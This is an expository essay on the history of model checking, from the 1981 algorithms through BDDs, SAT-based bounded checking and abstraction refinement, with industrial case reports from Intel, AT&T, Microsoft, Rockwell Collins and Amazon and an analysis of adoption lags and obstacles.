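Neither flaw is known to have cost anyone money, but zero knowledge makes this hard to establish. Outsiders can see how many coins enter and leave a private pool, but not what happens inside. If 100 coins go in and a cheat forges 30 and withdraws them, the public total falls to 70, as it would after an honest withdrawal. The shortage appears only when the owners of the original 100 try to withdraw more than 70. After the Orchard repair, Zcash closed that pool to new deposits and limited how much could leave.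 This protects the total supply, but honest owners could still be unable to withdraw if forged coins left first. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* says that its public tracker of coins moving to the new pool measures adoption and does not confirm the supply.

In both cases, the developers argued that probably nobody had exploited the flaw, since experts had missed it for years. Wilcox and colleagues still told users not to rely on that assessment.

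Incident reports cannot show how many flaws remain, because the number found depends on how hard people search. Reports became more frequent in 2026 as AI tools improved, and zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reported seven more bugs, which automated testing had found in three zkVMs. The Orchard flaw was four years old by then, so the increase need not mean that programmers had become more careless. Two independent searches of the same code would give a better estimate. If one team found ten flaws, another found eight, and four were on both lists, the second team would have found 40% of the first team's flaws. This would suggest that the second team had found about 40% of all the flaws, for a total of about 20, including six that neither team had found. That estimate assumes that all the flaws are equally easy to find, but the Orchard flaw had escaped some of the field's best cryptographers.

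## Model checking: the algorithm and the size of system it could handle

Model checking began as a way to have a computer check every case of a design, so that finding a mistake would not depend on an expert noticing it. Cryptographers, for example, missed the flaw in Zcash's Orchard circuit for four years.

In the 1970s, rigorously showing that a program was correct meant writing a proof by hand. Allen Emerson told Communications of the ACM in 2008 that this led to "15-page papers proving that a half-page program was correct". In 1981 Emerson and Edmund Clarke in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently proposed a method that needed no hand-written proofs. Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking* dates the American paper to a workshop in May 1981 and the French work to a technical report in June, which Queille and Sifakis presented at a conference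 the following April.

### A lock with nine states

The system's states and steps form a graph, and the engineer writes the property in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli suggested in 1977 that this logic suited programs that run side by side. Clarke and Emerson's version also distinguishes what happens on every path through the graph from what happens on at least one, so an engineer can state that a machine will certainly restart, or only that a restart is always possible.

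Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1983), illustrate the method with two programs that share a resource. Each program is always in one of three regions: noncritical (N), where it doesn't need the resource; trying (T), where it waits for the resource; or critical (C), where it uses the resource. The table describes a lock that gives the resource to whichever program asked first.

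| State | Program 1 | Program 2 | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | N | N | 2, 3 |
| 2 | T | N | 4, 6 |
| 3 | N | T | 5, 7 |
| 4 | C | N | 1, 8 |
| 5 | N | C | 1, 9 |
| 6 | T, asked first | T | 8 |
| 7 | T | T, asked first | 9 |
| 8 | C | T | 3 |
| 9 | T | C | 2 |

The two programs must never use the resource at the same time. No reachable state has a C in both columns, so this property holds.

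Program 1 should also never wait forever. To check this, the algorithm finds every state from which program 1 is certain to reach its critical region:

1. It labels the states where program 1 is already there, which are 4 and 8.
2. It labels any state whose next states all have the label. State 6 leads only to 8, so it gets the label.
3. It repeats this step. State 2 leads to 4 and 6, so it comes next, followed by state 9, which leads only to 2, and state 7, which leads only to 9.
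4. It stops when nothing changes. States 1, 3 and 5 never get the label, because program 2 could go on using the resource while program 1 never asks for it.

Program 1 is waiting in states 2, 6, 7 and 9. All four have the label, so the property holds.

Now suppose the programmer forgets to record who asked first. States 6 and 7 become a single state from which either program may enter. The algorithm labels states 4 and 8 and then stops, because every other state has at least one next state without the label. The property therefore fails. In one counterexample, program 1 asks, and then program 2 asks, enters and leaves over and over, forever, while program 1 waits. Clarke's first tool at Carnegie Mellon University did not produce counterexamples. His student Michael Browne added them to a later tool in 1984.

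The result also depends on what the engineer assumes about the system's surroundings. Clarke and colleagues checked a protocol that resends a message until the receiver acknowledges it. The requirement that every message eventually arrives was false, because the channel might lose every copy. It became true once they set the checker to ignore paths on which the channel fails forever.

### The first tools

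Working programs appeared almost as soon as the theory. Sifakis's home page, *Joseph Sifakis*, dates Queille's program CESAR to 1980–82 and calls it the first model checker. Clarke and Emerson also had a student write one, but it mishandled properties about what must eventually happen. They discovered the error while demonstrating the program to Gregor Bochmann, an expert on communication protocols. Clarke wrote a replacement, EMC, in the autumn of 1982.

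Searching through a system's states was not new. Gerard Holzmann told Clarke that his program pan had found a real bug in telephone switching software on 21 November 1980, six months before the workshop paper. If pan counts as a model checker, the first prototype came before the first theorem. In Bochmann's view, model checking added nothing new to the search, but temporal logic gave engineers a more elegant way to describe what must eventually happen.

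The early tools could handle only small systems. The 1981 algorithm's running time grew with the square of the number of states, and Clarke doubted that it could have handled a thousand. The 1983 algorithm took time proportional to the number of states, and its designers recommended it for systems of up to a few thousand states. EMC eventually handled between 10,000 and 100,000 states at about 100 a second, so the largest systems took around 17 minutes. This was enough to find previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs. Clarke and Bud Mishra also used model checking to find a bug in a circuit from a well-known textbook on chip design.

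### State explosion

Industrial designs were still too large, because the number of states multiplies with every added part. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion possible combinations. EMC would have needed more than three years to check them all, and an eleventh component would have raised that to more than thirty. Data has the same effect, since a single 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion states.

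Researchers call this the state explosion problem. Emerson and colleagues say that no method can avoid it in every case, assuming that some problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory can't be solved quickly.

Researchers could run a model checker on toy designs straight away, unlike the early PCPs, because it did so little work per state. This let them find real errors and learn what was limiting it. Model checking had a prototype within about a year of its first papers, while the first prototype based on PCP theory came 26 years after the first interactive proofs. Both fields still needed new ideas before they could handle problems of practical size.

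### Describing states instead of listing them

In the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a model checker could handle much larger systems if it described sets of states instead of listing the states one by one. A short description can cover an enormous set. In a system with 100 bits of memory, for example, "the first bit is 1" describes about 6 × 10²⁹ states.

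McMillan stored these descriptions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), in a form that Randal Bryant had published in 1986. A BDD is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits, always in the same order, in which identical parts appear only once. The formula "(a and b) or (c and d)" has 16 combinations of values, but its diagram needs only four questions. The first is whether a is true. If it is, the next is whether b is true. If both are true, so is the formula. Otherwise the next question is about c and, if c is true, the last is about d.

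The order of the questions can greatly affect the size of the diagram. For a formula with 20 such pairs, a diagram that deals with one pair at a time needs 40 questions. If the questions about the first member of every pair come before any about the second members, the diagram has to keep track of 20 answers at once and needs about 2.1 million questions.

The labelling algorithm works as before, but each pass now labels a whole set of states by combining diagrams. For a given order of questions, each set has only one possible diagram, so the checker can compare the latest diagram with the previous one to see whether anything has changed.

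*Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) tested the method on a simple processor circuit that reads two numbers from its registers, combines them and writes back the result. With 12-bit registers, the circuit had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. Listing them at a billion a second would take nearly five trillion years, and published methods that listed states had handled at most 10⁸. With 8-bit registers, the diagram of the circuit's possible steps had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation.

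The diagram grew only in proportion to the number of bits per register, because the circuit had a regular structure. When it added two numbers, only a carry passed from one binary digit to the next, so the diagram could represent the digits one at a time. In multiplication, each digit affects many others, and Bryant proved that BDDs for multipliers grow exponentially whatever the order of the questions.

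### Searching for short counterexamples

By the late 1990s, checkers based on BDDs could usually handle hundreds of state variables, but beyond that the diagrams often outgrew the available memory. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues replaced the diagrams with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. In their method, bounded model checking, the formula describes a run of the system that starts in a permitted state, takes a fixed number of permitted steps and violates the property. Any values that make the formula true give a counterexample. If there are none, the checker tries more steps.

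Their example is a three-bit register that should eventually contain only zeros. At each step the bits shift one place and a 0 should enter at the end, but a design error makes a 1 enter instead. A finite trace can prove that something never happens only if the trace loops. The formula therefore describes three states in a row, each with at least one 1, and a step from the last state back to one of the three. The solver can satisfy it by setting every bit to 1, because 111 is always followed by 111.

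Biere and colleagues tested the method on designs they knew were difficult for BDDs. In one test, they checked whether two circuits for multiplying 16-bit numbers gave the same result. A standard BDD-based checker had not finished the eighth output bit after 17 hours, and an improved one needed more than a gigabyte of memory for the ninth. One of the SAT solvers verified all 16 bits in about 18 minutes, using at most 5 megabytes.

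Failing to find a counterexample within a fixed number of steps does not generally prove that the design is correct. If a 32-bit counter causes an error only at its highest value, the shortest counterexample has more than four billion steps. The search becomes a proof once it covers enough steps to reach every state the design can enter, but that number is often too large to search or too hard to calculate. Biere and colleagues had no such number for a circuit that controls access to a shared resource, so they could only rule out counterexamples of particular lengths, such as 5 and 10.

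Engineers accepted this weaker result. In the 2009 lecture by Emerson and colleagues, Clarke said that bounded model checking of hardware with SAT solvers was probably the most widely used form of model checking. He cited a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements, in which the solver took 69 seconds to find a bug 37 steps from the start.

### What the state counts measure

Clarke summarised the growth in capacity in his 2008 interview and in the lecture. His state counts are easier to understand when converted to bits of memory, since each added bit doubles the number of possible states.

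| Method | Number of states | Equivalent memory | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, 1981 | Probably under 1,000 | Under 10 bits | Prove a property or refute it |
| EMC, from 1982 | About 40,000 | 15 bits | Prove a property or refute it |
| First results with BDDs | Over 10²⁰ | 66 bits | Prove a property or refute it |
| BDDs after later refinements | 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹²⁰ | 330 to 400 bits | Prove a property or refute it |
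| Bounded model checking, from the late 1990s | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 33,000 bits | Find errors |

A system needs only about 42 bytes of memory to have 10¹⁰⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and about 4 kilobytes to have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. From EMC to the best results with BDDs, the number of states rose by a factor of more than 10¹¹⁵, but the memory a system needs to have that many states rose only about 26-fold.

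The largest figures also come from favourable cases. A BDD-based checker could handle a pipeline with 10²⁹ states but fail on a 16-bit multiplier, so the number of states doesn't reliably predict whether a check will succeed. The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because a checker can find an error in a system without covering all its states.

These figures are for the model given to the checker, which may be much simpler than the actual product. Clarke said the most important technique for coping with state explosion was removing the parts of a design that do not affect the property being checked. He said in 2008 that even with all these methods, "we're always behind" the growing complexity of new systems.

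### Simplifying software automatically

Software was harder to check than hardware. Engineers can translate a circuit directly into a finite model, but a program may use large amounts of data, and its parts often run without a common clock. Clarke and his colleagues developed counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which generalised Robert Kurshan's earlier technique for circuits. The checker starts with a simple model and adds detail only when a false alarm shows that the model needs it.

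Suppose a program takes a lock if x is greater than 0, does some work that leaves x unchanged, and then releases the lock if x is greater than 0. The program should never finish while holding the lock. If x has 32 bits, x and the lock have more than eight billion possible combinations of values.

1. The checker ignores x and keeps track only of the lock and the program's position. At each test of x, the model allows either outcome.
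2. It finds a counterexample in which the program takes the lock and then skips the release.
3. It compares this trace with the real program. The trace requires x to be greater than 0 at the first test but not at the second, which is impossible.
4. It adds one bit to the model, recording whether x is greater than 0, and checks again. This time the property holds.

The final model has only four combinations of values for each position in the program. Leaving out details can add paths to the model but cannot remove any, so a property that holds on every path in the model also holds on every path in the real program.

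Many software model checkers work this way, including Microsoft's tool for device drivers. In the 2008 interview, Sifakis estimated that model checking could handle programs of around 10,000 lines. He added that nobody yet knew how to build faithful models of software together with the hardware it runs on.

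## Case reports of model checking at chip makers and software companies

Model checking reached a commercial product within three years of the 1981 papers. Clarke and Kurshan (1996) report in *Computer-aided verification* that Gerard Holzmann verified the software for a specialised network protocol at Bell Labs in 1984. Holzmann had been searching telephone software for errors since 1980, so Bell Labs did not have to learn the method from outsiders. Routine use came much later and, by companies' own accounts, at different times for different kinds of design.

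### Telephone software and shared memory

AT&T's NewCoRe project ran from 1989 to 1992. Clarke and Wing's *Formal Methods* describes it as the company's first full-scale use of formal verification in a routine software project. Five "verification engineers" worked on a protocol for digital telephone networks. They wrote 145 requirements in temporal logic, checked 7,500 lines of design code with a special-purpose model checker, and found 112 errors. About 55% of the original requirements were logically inconsistent, so part of the benefit came from having to write them down precisely.

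The first successes in hardware involved computers with several processors. Each processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If one processor changes a bank balance from 100 to 80, the others must stop using their old copies. The processors coordinate this by exchanging messages under a cache coherence protocol, and a mistake in the protocol may cause errors only when messages arrive in an unusual order.

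Encore Computer Corporation was the first company to use computer-aided verification on a cache coherence protocol, working with Carnegie Mellon University researchers on Gigamax, a machine with many processors. In *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking*, McMillan calls cache protocols "perhaps the earliest commercial application of model checking" and cites a 1991 paper. Holzmann's 1984 work was earlier, if his kind of search counts as model checking.

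In 1992 Clarke and his students at Carnegie Mellon used McMillan's model checker, SMV, on the cache protocol in Futurebus+, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE. The protocol's designers had started in 1988 and relied on informal checks. Clarke's group wrote a precise model of the protocol and found several errors that everyone else had missed. In *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, Clarke (1994) said he believed this was the first time anyone had used formal methods to find nontrivial errors in an IEEE standard. Also in 1992, David Dill's group at Stanford found errors in another IEEE cache protocol, which engineers had already simulated and even implemented.

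Eleven years after model checking was invented, the two IEEE studies showed that it could find mistakes in real designs. But university researchers did the work, and no manufacturer yet depended on model checking.

A case at Fujitsu shows why a manufacturer might want model checking. During field tests, a communications chip began to lose and duplicate data a few seconds after power-up. Reproducing the fault in simulation would have taken hundreds of millions of clock cycles. Ben Chen, a Fujitsu engineer who already knew formal verification, checked the main components with the model checker SMV and found nothing wrong. He then built a small model of how the components were connected. SMV found in less than half an hour that the same address could appear twice in a queue. The shortest route to the error took more than 50 clock cycles.

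### The Pentium bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives about 1.33382, but the chip returned 1.33374. Intel explained that a faulty script had left a few values out of a table the chip used for division.

In the press release announcing its replacement policy, Intel (1994) estimated that the flaw affected one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. A test of a billion random divisions would have had about a 10% chance of finding it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Offer Replacements for Flawed Chip*, Intel had known of the problem since the summer and at first questioned customers about whether they needed a new chip. On 20 December it offered a replacement to any owner who wanted one. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pre-tax charge of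 $475 million.

Work on formal verification in the chip industry had started before this loss, though people often credit the loss with introducing it. According to the timeline in *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), Intel and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, funded academic research on verifying arithmetic circuits from 1990 to 1994, including work by Clarke and by Randal Bryant. IBM's in-house model checker, RuleBase, dates from 1993. AT&T had finished NewCoRe two years before the bug became public.

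The bug probably did speed up the work at Intel. The company set up a research group on formal verification in early 1995, and within two years the group had checked properties of parts of the floating-point unit in the next processor, the Pentium Pro. The chip still had errors, and O'Leary's timeline includes one found in 1997. That year, the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997) reported a flaw that Intel expected to repair with software. By 1998 the group had verified the complete floating-point unit against a high-level specification. Production use began in 1999, five years after the Pentium bug and nine years after the funded research started.

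One reason for the delay is that model checkers worked poorly on the kind of circuit that contained the bug. Clarke and Kurshan wrote in 1996 that arithmetic circuits might remain beyond purely automatic methods, and that a verifier who failed to examine the faulty script or its output would have missed the error anyway. A company that bought an ordinary model checker in 1995 would therefore have had little protection against another division bug.

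Intel's researchers had to combine two methods. They verified each stage of the circuit, such as the one that adds up partial products, with an automatic tool related to model checking. They then used a theorem prover, a program that helps a person construct a formal proof, to show that the stages together performed the correct arithmetic. The Pentium bug gave Intel a strong reason to pay for this research, but it still took years.

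By June 1996, AT&T, Bell Labs, Cadence, IBM, Intel and Motorola had internal verification programmes, according to Clarke and Kurshan. Vendors had released or announced at least four commercial tools. Two were general model checkers, including FormalCheck from Lucent's Bell Labs, and the other two tested whether two versions of a circuit were equivalent.

Clarke and Wing describe an early trial of FormalCheck at a Bell Labs design centre in Madrid. The designers had almost finished a data transmitter and expected no errors. The verification team specified six properties in five hours, and one failed, revealing a bug that would probably have caused lost transmissions. The centre then planned to include model checking in its standard design process.

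### Replacing some of the tests at Intel

Intel first used property checking on a wide scale for the Pentium 4. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* reports that engineers wrote about 14,000 specifications and found 18 critical bugs before the company made the first chips. Intel counted 7,855 logic bugs in the design during the same stage, so the 18 were about 0.2% of the total. Intel intended simulation to find the easy bugs first and property checking to find the rest. The investment made sense only if a bug that simulation missed could be very expensive.

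For the Core i7, Intel used formal verification in place of most testing of the execution cluster, a large component that carries out the chip's calculations and handles more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues described the work in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009).

Testing could not cover every case, because an instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. Simulating the whole chip was also slow. The simulation ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion, so simulating one second of the processor's operation on a single machine would have taken about 30 years.

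The team mainly used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on letters instead of numbers. If a circuit adds two one-bit numbers, a and b, the simulation returns a formula for each output, such as "a and b" for the carry. Comparing the formulas with the specification covers every input at once. Like many model checkers, the method stores its formulas as BDDs, but it required a lot of manual work. For the control logic, engineers had to find and state about 800 conditions that always hold inside the circuit.

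Between five and eight people worked on the project at a time, for a total of about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say that a team doing conventional testing would have been about as large, or slightly smaller. The project team still used simulation for early checks but dropped the tests that normally try to cover every interesting case.

Three bugs escaped into the first manufactured chips, fewer than from any other cluster, and Intel fixed them before the design was ready for production. Simulation of the whole chip caught two more that formal verification had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to verification work not finished in time. In one case, the circuit matched its specification, but both had inherited material from an earlier project and lacked a change that the designers had intended.

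According to O'Leary, by 2016 Intel applied formal verification to the arithmetic circuits in nearly all its processor and graphics designs. Engineers can specify arithmetic exactly, he notes, but they describe most other functions in English text and diagrams. This may explain why another Intel account sounds much less positive. *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, 2022), from the company's graphics business, opens with the question of why adoption is still low.

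Adoption across the wider industry is harder to judge. Alur, Henzinger and Vardi (2015) write in *Theory in Practice for System Design and Verification* that verification groups at companies such as Intel and Motorola routinely use model checkers on difficult designs. They describe specialist groups at large companies and do not give the proportion of chip projects that use property checking, so their account cannot establish whether the industry has passed either of Redwine and Riddle's thresholds for popularity, 40% and 70%.

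Later improvements to model checking spread faster than the original method. Biere and Kröning write in *SAT Based Model Checking* that industry adopted bounded model checking immediately after its publication in 1999. Schubert's account supports this, since Intel was using its own bounded model checker on Pentium 4 designs by 2003. By then Intel already had specifications, trained staff and a place for such a tool in its design process.

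### Device drivers and cockpit displays

Microsoft's SLAM project applied model checking to device drivers, the programs that let Windows operate hardware such as printers and network cards. The project produced the Static Driver Verifier, which checks whether a driver follows the rules for calling Windows functions. For example, a driver that takes a lock must release it and must not try to take it again before then.

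Drivers suited the method because the same rules apply to many of them, so specialists can write a specification once for every driver developer to use. The rules mostly concern the order of calls, so the checker can ignore much of a driver's data. Many drivers are also fairly short.

Alur and colleagues call the tool a prominent success of software model checking, but they do not say how many bugs it found or how many of its alarms were false. They cite a 2011 retrospective by Thomas Ball, Vladimir Levin and Sriram Rajamani, *A decade of software model checking with SLAM*, which suggests that the project started around 2001. The computing society ACM's 2008 Turing Award announcement, *Researchers Created Model Checking Technique for Hardware and Software Designers*, already listed device drivers among the common uses of model checking, so the lag from 1981 was at most 27 years.

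Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how the aircraft electronics company Rockwell Collins checked software that controls what appears on cockpit displays. If a display fails, this software must move critical flight information to another one. It uses only true-or-false values and short lists of options, which made it well suited to model checking. The engineers checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions.

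Miller credits much of the success to a program that translated the engineers' design models into the model checker's language. At first the translation needed a lot of manual work. Once it took only a few minutes, the developers began to write properties themselves, and by the end of the project they ran the checker after every design change.

In an earlier Rockwell Collins flight control project, the model checker found 17 errors. The product's engineers judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 and would probably have missed another. Few case reports include such a comparison, but a count of bugs found by model checking is little evidence of its value if ordinary tests would soon have found the same ones.

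### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services stores data for other companies on large numbers of machines, any of which can fail. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report that its engineers began using formal specification and model checking in 2011, 30 years after model checking was invented.

The effort at Amazon began with one engineer, Chris Newcombe, who was unhappy with the number of bugs in systems he had designed and reviewed. He did not at first consider formal methods because he shared the common view that they worked only on tiny problems. He changed his mind after reading that Pamela Zave had used the Alloy language to find serious bugs in a respected network protocol. Alloy could not easily describe the complicated data in Amazon's systems, so he looked for something similar and found TLA+ in the appendix of a research paper.

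TLA+ is a language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport for describing systems using sets and logic. It comes with a model checker, TLC. Newcombe was reassured to learn that engineers at the computer maker DEC, later part of Compaq, had used TLA+ on cache protocols for their Alpha processors. *TLA Verification of Cache Coherence Protocols*, Compaq's account of the work, reports that the first of these protocols was too complex to verify completely, but the results were good enough to justify a second project in which engineers worked alongside researchers.

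Newcombe then tried to persuade his colleagues, who had almost no spare time for new methods. The first big success came with DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012. Tim Rath, who had designed how it copies data and recovers from failures, had already tested the code extensively with simulated faults and written informal proofs. He learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, the model checker found that a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps could lose customers' data. Checking the specification eventually revealed three bugs, which took up to 35 steps to reproduce.

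By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. New users typically got useful results after two or three weeks. Newcombe and colleagues list results for six components, with specifications of 102 to 939 lines. Model checking found at least 11 bugs across five of them. In the sixth, it missed a bug that could make the component stall, because the engineers had checked only that the component would do nothing wrong, not that it would keep making progress.

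The engineers also used their models to test proposed changes. In several cases the model checker showed that a faster design was safe, so they adopted a change they would otherwise have considered too risky.

Ten years later, the company gave a less optimistic account of how easily engineers learn the method. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, reports that as TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled with it because it looks more like mathematics than programming. A 2023 conference abstract, *TLA+ at AWS*, reports that more than 100 models were made inside Amazon, but not how many teams made them.

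Since 2019 Amazon has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of state machines that exchange messages, which is closer to how they already think about their services. Teams on many of the company's main products have used P. The team behind the storage service S3 relied on it when they changed S3 so that anyone reading a file would always get the latest version.

These models describe a design, but the code that implements it may still contain mistakes. In 2023 Amazon built PObserve, a tool that checks records of a running system's behaviour against the P specification. Unlike a model checker, it covers only behaviour that has occurred.

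Brooker and Desai still say the steep learning curve and need for specialist knowledge are the main obstacles to wider use. They expect AI assistants to help by drafting models and specifications. According to the 2015 report, Amazon was already applying formal methods "routinely" to complex systems, so the date of routine use depends on whether that means use on the most critical services or use by most engineers.

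### Which cases companies publish

Companies have little reason to publish a trial that failed, and the people who write case reports have often promoted the method themselves. Newcombe campaigned for TLA+ at Amazon and is the first author of the report on its success there. Desai helped create P. Their reports mention some failures, as do those from Intel and Compaq, but all these reports come from projects that the companies considered worthwhile. If nine companies gave up on a tool and a tenth published a success, readers would see only the success.

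Publication bias also affects dates. Miller points out that industry has less need than researchers to publicise its use of formal methods, and that companies often keep their systems private. Case reports probably make model checking look more reliable than it was for a typical company, but they also make some of the lags look longer than they were.

### The lags

Model checking had commercial uses in both hardware and software within about ten years, usually with the method's inventors closely involved. Product teams took much longer to use it as part of their normal work. The lags in the table start from 1981.

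| Milestone | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | |
| Encore checks the Gigamax cache protocol | By 1991 | At most 10 |
| Researchers find errors in the Futurebus+ standard | 1992 | 11 |
| Intel begins production use on floating-point circuits | 1999 | 18 |
| Intel replaces most testing of the Core i7 execution cluster | By 2009 | At most 28 |
| Intel verifies virtually all its arithmetic circuits | By 2016 | At most 35 |
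| Most chip projects use property checking | No reliable date | Unknown |
| **Software** | | |
| Holzmann verifies a network protocol at Bell Labs | 1984 | 3 |
| AT&T starts NewCoRe | 1989 | 8 |
| Model checking of device drivers is in common use | By 2008 | At most 27 |
| Amazon engineers begin using TLA+ | 2011 | 30 |
| Seven Amazon teams use TLA+ | By 2015 | At most 34 |
| Most software developers use model checking | Not reached by 2025 | More than 44 |

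## Comparisons across technologies: how typical the lags are, and what shortened them

Model checking matured at about the usual pace for software technology. Proofs that someone knows a secret reached products unusually fast, while proofs about general computations took unusually long. The best baseline for this comparison is Redwine and Riddle's 1985 study, "Software Technology Maturation".

### Studies that timed many technologies

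Redwine and Riddle wanted to find out how to speed up the spread of new software technology. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes how they compared fourteen case studies by specialists. The cases ranged from whole fields, such as compiler construction, to single products, such as the Unix operating system, and even included an Air Force regulation. Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six phases:

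1. Basic research: people explore ideas.
2. Concept formulation: someone has a key idea or has stated the problem clearly.
3. Development and extension: a paper or demonstration presents a clear solution.
4. Internal exploration: the developers have a usable version and try it on real problems.
5. External exploration: people outside the development group use it.
6. Popularization: production-quality or commercial versions spread.

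Pfleeger reports that technologies took 11 to 23 years to go from concept formulation to popularization, with an average of 17. Locklear counts the 23 years from basic research, the phase before concept formulation, so the starting point could be either phase.

Model checking falls within this range. Vendors were offering commercial tools by 1996, 15 years after the first papers and 19 years after Pnueli proposed using temporal logic. Fiat and Shamir's protocol took only four years to reach satellite television. Proofs about general computations took longer than any case in the study. Even counting from the 1991 paper on checking untrusted machines, they took 25 years to reach Zcash.

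Redwine and Riddle found an average lag of 17 years, but they thought they had too few cases to establish a normal lag and doubted that anyone could predict one technology's timeline from those of others. Only six of their fourteen technologies had reached the last phase by 1985, and formal verification was still in the fifth. One major branch of formal verification is deductive verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification. Forty years later, *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) describes it as "still not a mainstream technique".

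A short lag also doesn't show that a technology works. Pfleeger notes that many companies adopted the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for improving how they develop software, before anyone had measured its effects. The British Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how much they helped.

A chart in the US National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) uses a much later endpoint, an industry with a billion dollars in annual revenue. It traces eight areas of computing from research in universities and companies, through the first significant product, to that endpoint. According to the computer scientist Mark Hill, personal computers reached a billion dollars in annual revenue in the mid-1980s and ten billion in the early 2000s.

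The National Research Council chose "prominent examples", so research that led to no large industry had little chance of appearing. The chart also had a political use. The Council recounts that presentations to Congress included it, and that it countered the belief that the computer industry could sustain itself without outside research. The chart is therefore good evidence that large industries can grow out of decades of research, but poor evidence of how often research leads to one.

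The chart has no track for verification and leaves out theoretical research, which the Council considers equally important. Model checking may have helped Intel sell processors, but the chart would count that revenue under microprocessors. A method that prevents errors in products may never become an industry of its own, even if many engineers use it.

### What experts blame for slow adoption

Other researchers have asked experts why industry has been slow to adopt formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes model checking. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol started with a list of people who had led or spoken at one industrial conference series. They extended the list to 230 names, cut it to 170 and received 130 replies, including from Emerson and Sifakis.

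Only 3.1% of the respondents called the effect on industrial software development a success, while 63.8% called it a partial success. Each could select up to 12 obstacles from a list. The results included:

| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools are limited and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods do not fit into industrial design processes | 66.9% |
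| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| The methods cost too much, with no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

The low figures at the bottom are hard to interpret, because people who thought other approaches worked better were unlikely to become leading experts in formal methods. An informal survey of the US aerospace industry, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, produced a similar list, headed by education, tools and the industrial environment. It covered 31 people at nine organisations, also chosen for their known interest or experience. The two surveys may agree partly because similar people answered them.

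Brugger and colleagues invited 56 practitioners of deductive verification, mainly through professional contacts, and interviewed 30. Seventeen of them had helped develop tools they used. Even this sympathetic group considered cost a major obstacle, and one interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". The contrast with the 2020 survey may arise because deductive verification requires a lot of manual work, while the survey also covered largely automatic methods. The interviewees also said that changing a program can invalidate its proof, so they preferred to verify code that rarely changes.

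*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) describes a team's search for tools to use on existing electronic warfare software. The team cited the leading obstacles from the 2020 survey and added two of its own, incomplete documentation and terminology that differs between tools.

### Testing the explanations against the two histories

These answers are opinions about causes. The histories of proof systems and model checking provide a rough test, because a real cause should usually be present where adoption was fast and missing where it was slow.

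The effort that proofs required, compared with the alternative, explains much of the history of proof systems. Proofs spread where they took little computation, as on television smart cards, or where nobody could redo the computation, as with Zcash's secret payments. Cloud customers, who could rerun a computation, mostly did without them. Effort explains less about the adoption of model checking. TLA+ became useful to Amazon's engineers within weeks, but most software developers still do not use model checking.

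Having a buyer who suffers from errors also helps. In 22 of the 29 interviews that Brugger and colleagues analysed, interviewees cited the importance of the software as a reason to verify it. Intel fits this explanation, since it expanded its work on formal verification after the Pentium bug. Satellite television fits less well, because Sky's first decoders did not enforce the test even though Sky had a strong reason to keep out pirate cards. Cloud customers can also suffer from wrong answers, but many settled for hardware attestation. Fear of errors creates demand for protection, but a weaker or cheaper product may meet it.

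Many of the early successes had a narrow first use, such as cache protocols, device drivers or a single type of private payment. Alur and colleagues write that every success they describe began with a compelling match between a research prototype and an industrial need. They selected only successes, however, so we cannot tell from their account how many well-matched prototypes failed. The method itself did not have to be narrow. The 2012 prototype by Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler had a fast prover but handled few kinds of computation, and the slower, more general Pinocchio reached a product first.

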